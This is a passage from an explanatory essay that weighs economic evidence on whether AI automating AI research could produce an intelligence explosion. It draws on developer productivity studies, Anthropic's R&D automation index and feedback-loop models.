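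The difference between the two estimates matters for whether software could improve explosively while the number of chips stays the same. The paper considers this plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require new ideas to become easier to find so quickly that a fixed team of human researchers could produce one without AI, which the paper considers unlikely.

A year later, both joined seven other economists in writing *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. The paper suggests that AI companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

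### More code but few more releases

Software companies provide better evidence, because AI has already multiplied one part of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who used AI tools with similar developers who didn't, and counted their commits (saved changes to code). Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. The total increase reached 140% with agents that work alongside a programmer, and 180% with agents that work alone.

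The effect shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that the same developers started 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. App stores received more new apps, but people didn't download or use more apps overall.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that people have become the bottleneck, and estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort. With that elasticity and equal weights, the formula above gives 1.24 times the output for 2.8 times the coding. This is close to the 30% rise in releases, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the estimate comes from the same developers.

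This is some of the best evidence for Chollet's side. A very large increase in one kind of work produced a modest increase in finished products, as he would expect. Downloads are a less convincing measure of usefulness, because people have limited time for apps however good they are. Someone who writes a program for their own office may never publish it. In his lecture for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan suggests that software may increasingly be made for one person or team, and most of it wouldn't appear in app stores.

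*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, but warns that the count doesn't show how much more usable software people produced. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) looked at open-source projects before and after they adopted AI and found no reliable increase in commits. Both findings can be true if developers mostly use AI to start new projects, while established projects still depend on a few people to check every change.

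### Research inside AI companies

Writing code is only part of AI research, so the effect on research could be larger or smaller. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its AI system, Claude, does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but does none of it fully autonomously.

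To build the index, Anthropic sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. Suppose the tasks Claude leads took no time and the other 74% took as long as before. If people had to do the tasks one after another, research would be only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

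According to Naam, OpenAI's figures show that its models completed 86% of the shortest research tasks, which would take a person less than 15 minutes, without human help. If a project required ten such tasks in a row, each with an independent 86% chance of success, the models would complete it without help only 22% of the time. Naam estimates that the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas benchmarks suggest they should manage tasks of about four hours. He found little change between the average for January to July and the figure for July alone, possibly because researchers give better models harder tasks.

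AI also has trouble improving work that people have already improved many times. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster over 82 steps. Each further 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500, and most of that time went on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an advanced entry. The same amount would have paid for enough human work to gain about 4%, but the AI models made only small contributions.

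### Whether the loop can sustain itself

An intelligence explosion needs a feedback loop strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three links and multiply their strengths. If the product is more than 1, each improvement in AI leads to faster improvement afterwards. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

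| Link | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in the efficiency of algorithms, relative to growth in research effort | About 1, since both roughly tripled each year |
| Increase in research effort for each point on the index | Unknown |
| Points gained on the index when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient | About 6.5 |

The unknown link therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point.

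To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, AI gave engineers little measurable help. The index rose by 16 points between that model and Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. To reach 15% a point, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, and they think even the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate.

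Their conclusion depends heavily on which figures they use. In a METR survey, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, or only 2% to 4% a point. But Cunningham and colleagues also mention an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. That would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which the loop would already exceed at 9%.

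They do expect the loop to strengthen. Anthropic compared research decisions by Claude models with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a less sceptical result by dividing research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. When AI takes over 90% of the tasks, the whole staff can work on the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many people. The table shows the most research that the same staff could produce with unlimited AI labour, compared with what they produce without AI. The middle column uses the elasticity from the study of GitHub developers, and the last column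 uses the paper's central value.

| Share of tasks that AI can do | Maximum if σ is 0.25 | Maximum if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 22 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | about 460 times | about 130,000 times |

So a low elasticity doesn't rule out an explosion if AI keeps taking over more of the work. An explosion also requires the supply of AI labour to grow, which means AI has to do more work with the same chips. The paper expresses each condition as a ratio that must be above 1, and estimates 3.45 for the spread of automation and 1.07 for the efficiency of AI labour. In simulations that varied the inputs across the published estimates, 49% produced an explosion, though the paper warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Learning the exact elasticity would remove only 2% of the uncertainty, while learning how fast efficiency improves would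 remove 45%.

The model behind this result doesn't include computing power for experiments, so it leaves out the shortage that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Its estimate for automation also relies on METR's benchmark, where the length of task that AI can complete has doubled every few months. If OpenAI's figures are typical, AI's progress on real research tasks hasn't followed that trend.

We can compare these estimates roughly by asking how strong the loop is relative to the strength it needs.

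| Source | Strength of the loop, where 1 is just enough |
|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | About 0.6 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | About 1 |

They use different models and measures, so the tenfold range partly comes from disagreement about what to count. None finds a loop clearly strong enough today, and none supports Chollet's stronger claim that thinking was never a significant bottleneck.

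### Getting round a bottleneck

Every ceiling in the first table assumes that *E* stays at 1, but a machine could use some of its extra thinking to increase *E*. Yudkowsky expects intelligent agents to get around shortages this way. If σ is 0.5, 100 times the thinking gives 1.98 times the output when *E* stays at 1, and 18 times the output when *E* rises to 10.

In AI research, one way to get more from a fixed supply of chips is to learn more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that if a test at a thousandth of full size predicted the full-size result, a company could run 1,000 times as many tests on the same chips. Better AI could also earn more money, which would pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold each year. If thinking became abundant and computing were the only bottleneck, research output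 would grow at about the same rate. That is far slower than an intelligence explosion, but much faster than the linear progress Chollet describes.

Some bottlenecks are harder to remove. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Paying for more clinical trials doesn't make a long one shorter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time needed to go round the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. A fixed wait for new chips, for example, would stop it from shrinking that far.

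Proponents also argue that the early effects of AI understate the later ones, just as factories gained little from electricity until their owners rebuilt them. The task model supports this, since moving from 50% to 90% automation raises the ceiling far more than moving from 0% to 50%. Patel agrees that current systems are less useful because they can't yet learn on the job as people do. But he expects AI to become good enough at research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. If he is right, figures from 2026 come from systems that lack the most important ability.

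This reply is reasonable, but people could use it to excuse almost any disappointing result. It is more convincing when it comes with predictions. If software companies are getting round their bottlenecks, releases should start to catch up with commits as the companies reorganise their work. If OpenAI's models are close to doing research alone, they should start to complete longer research tasks without help. If neither happens while AI systems keep improving on benchmarks, the evidence for Chollet's view will be much stronger than it is now.
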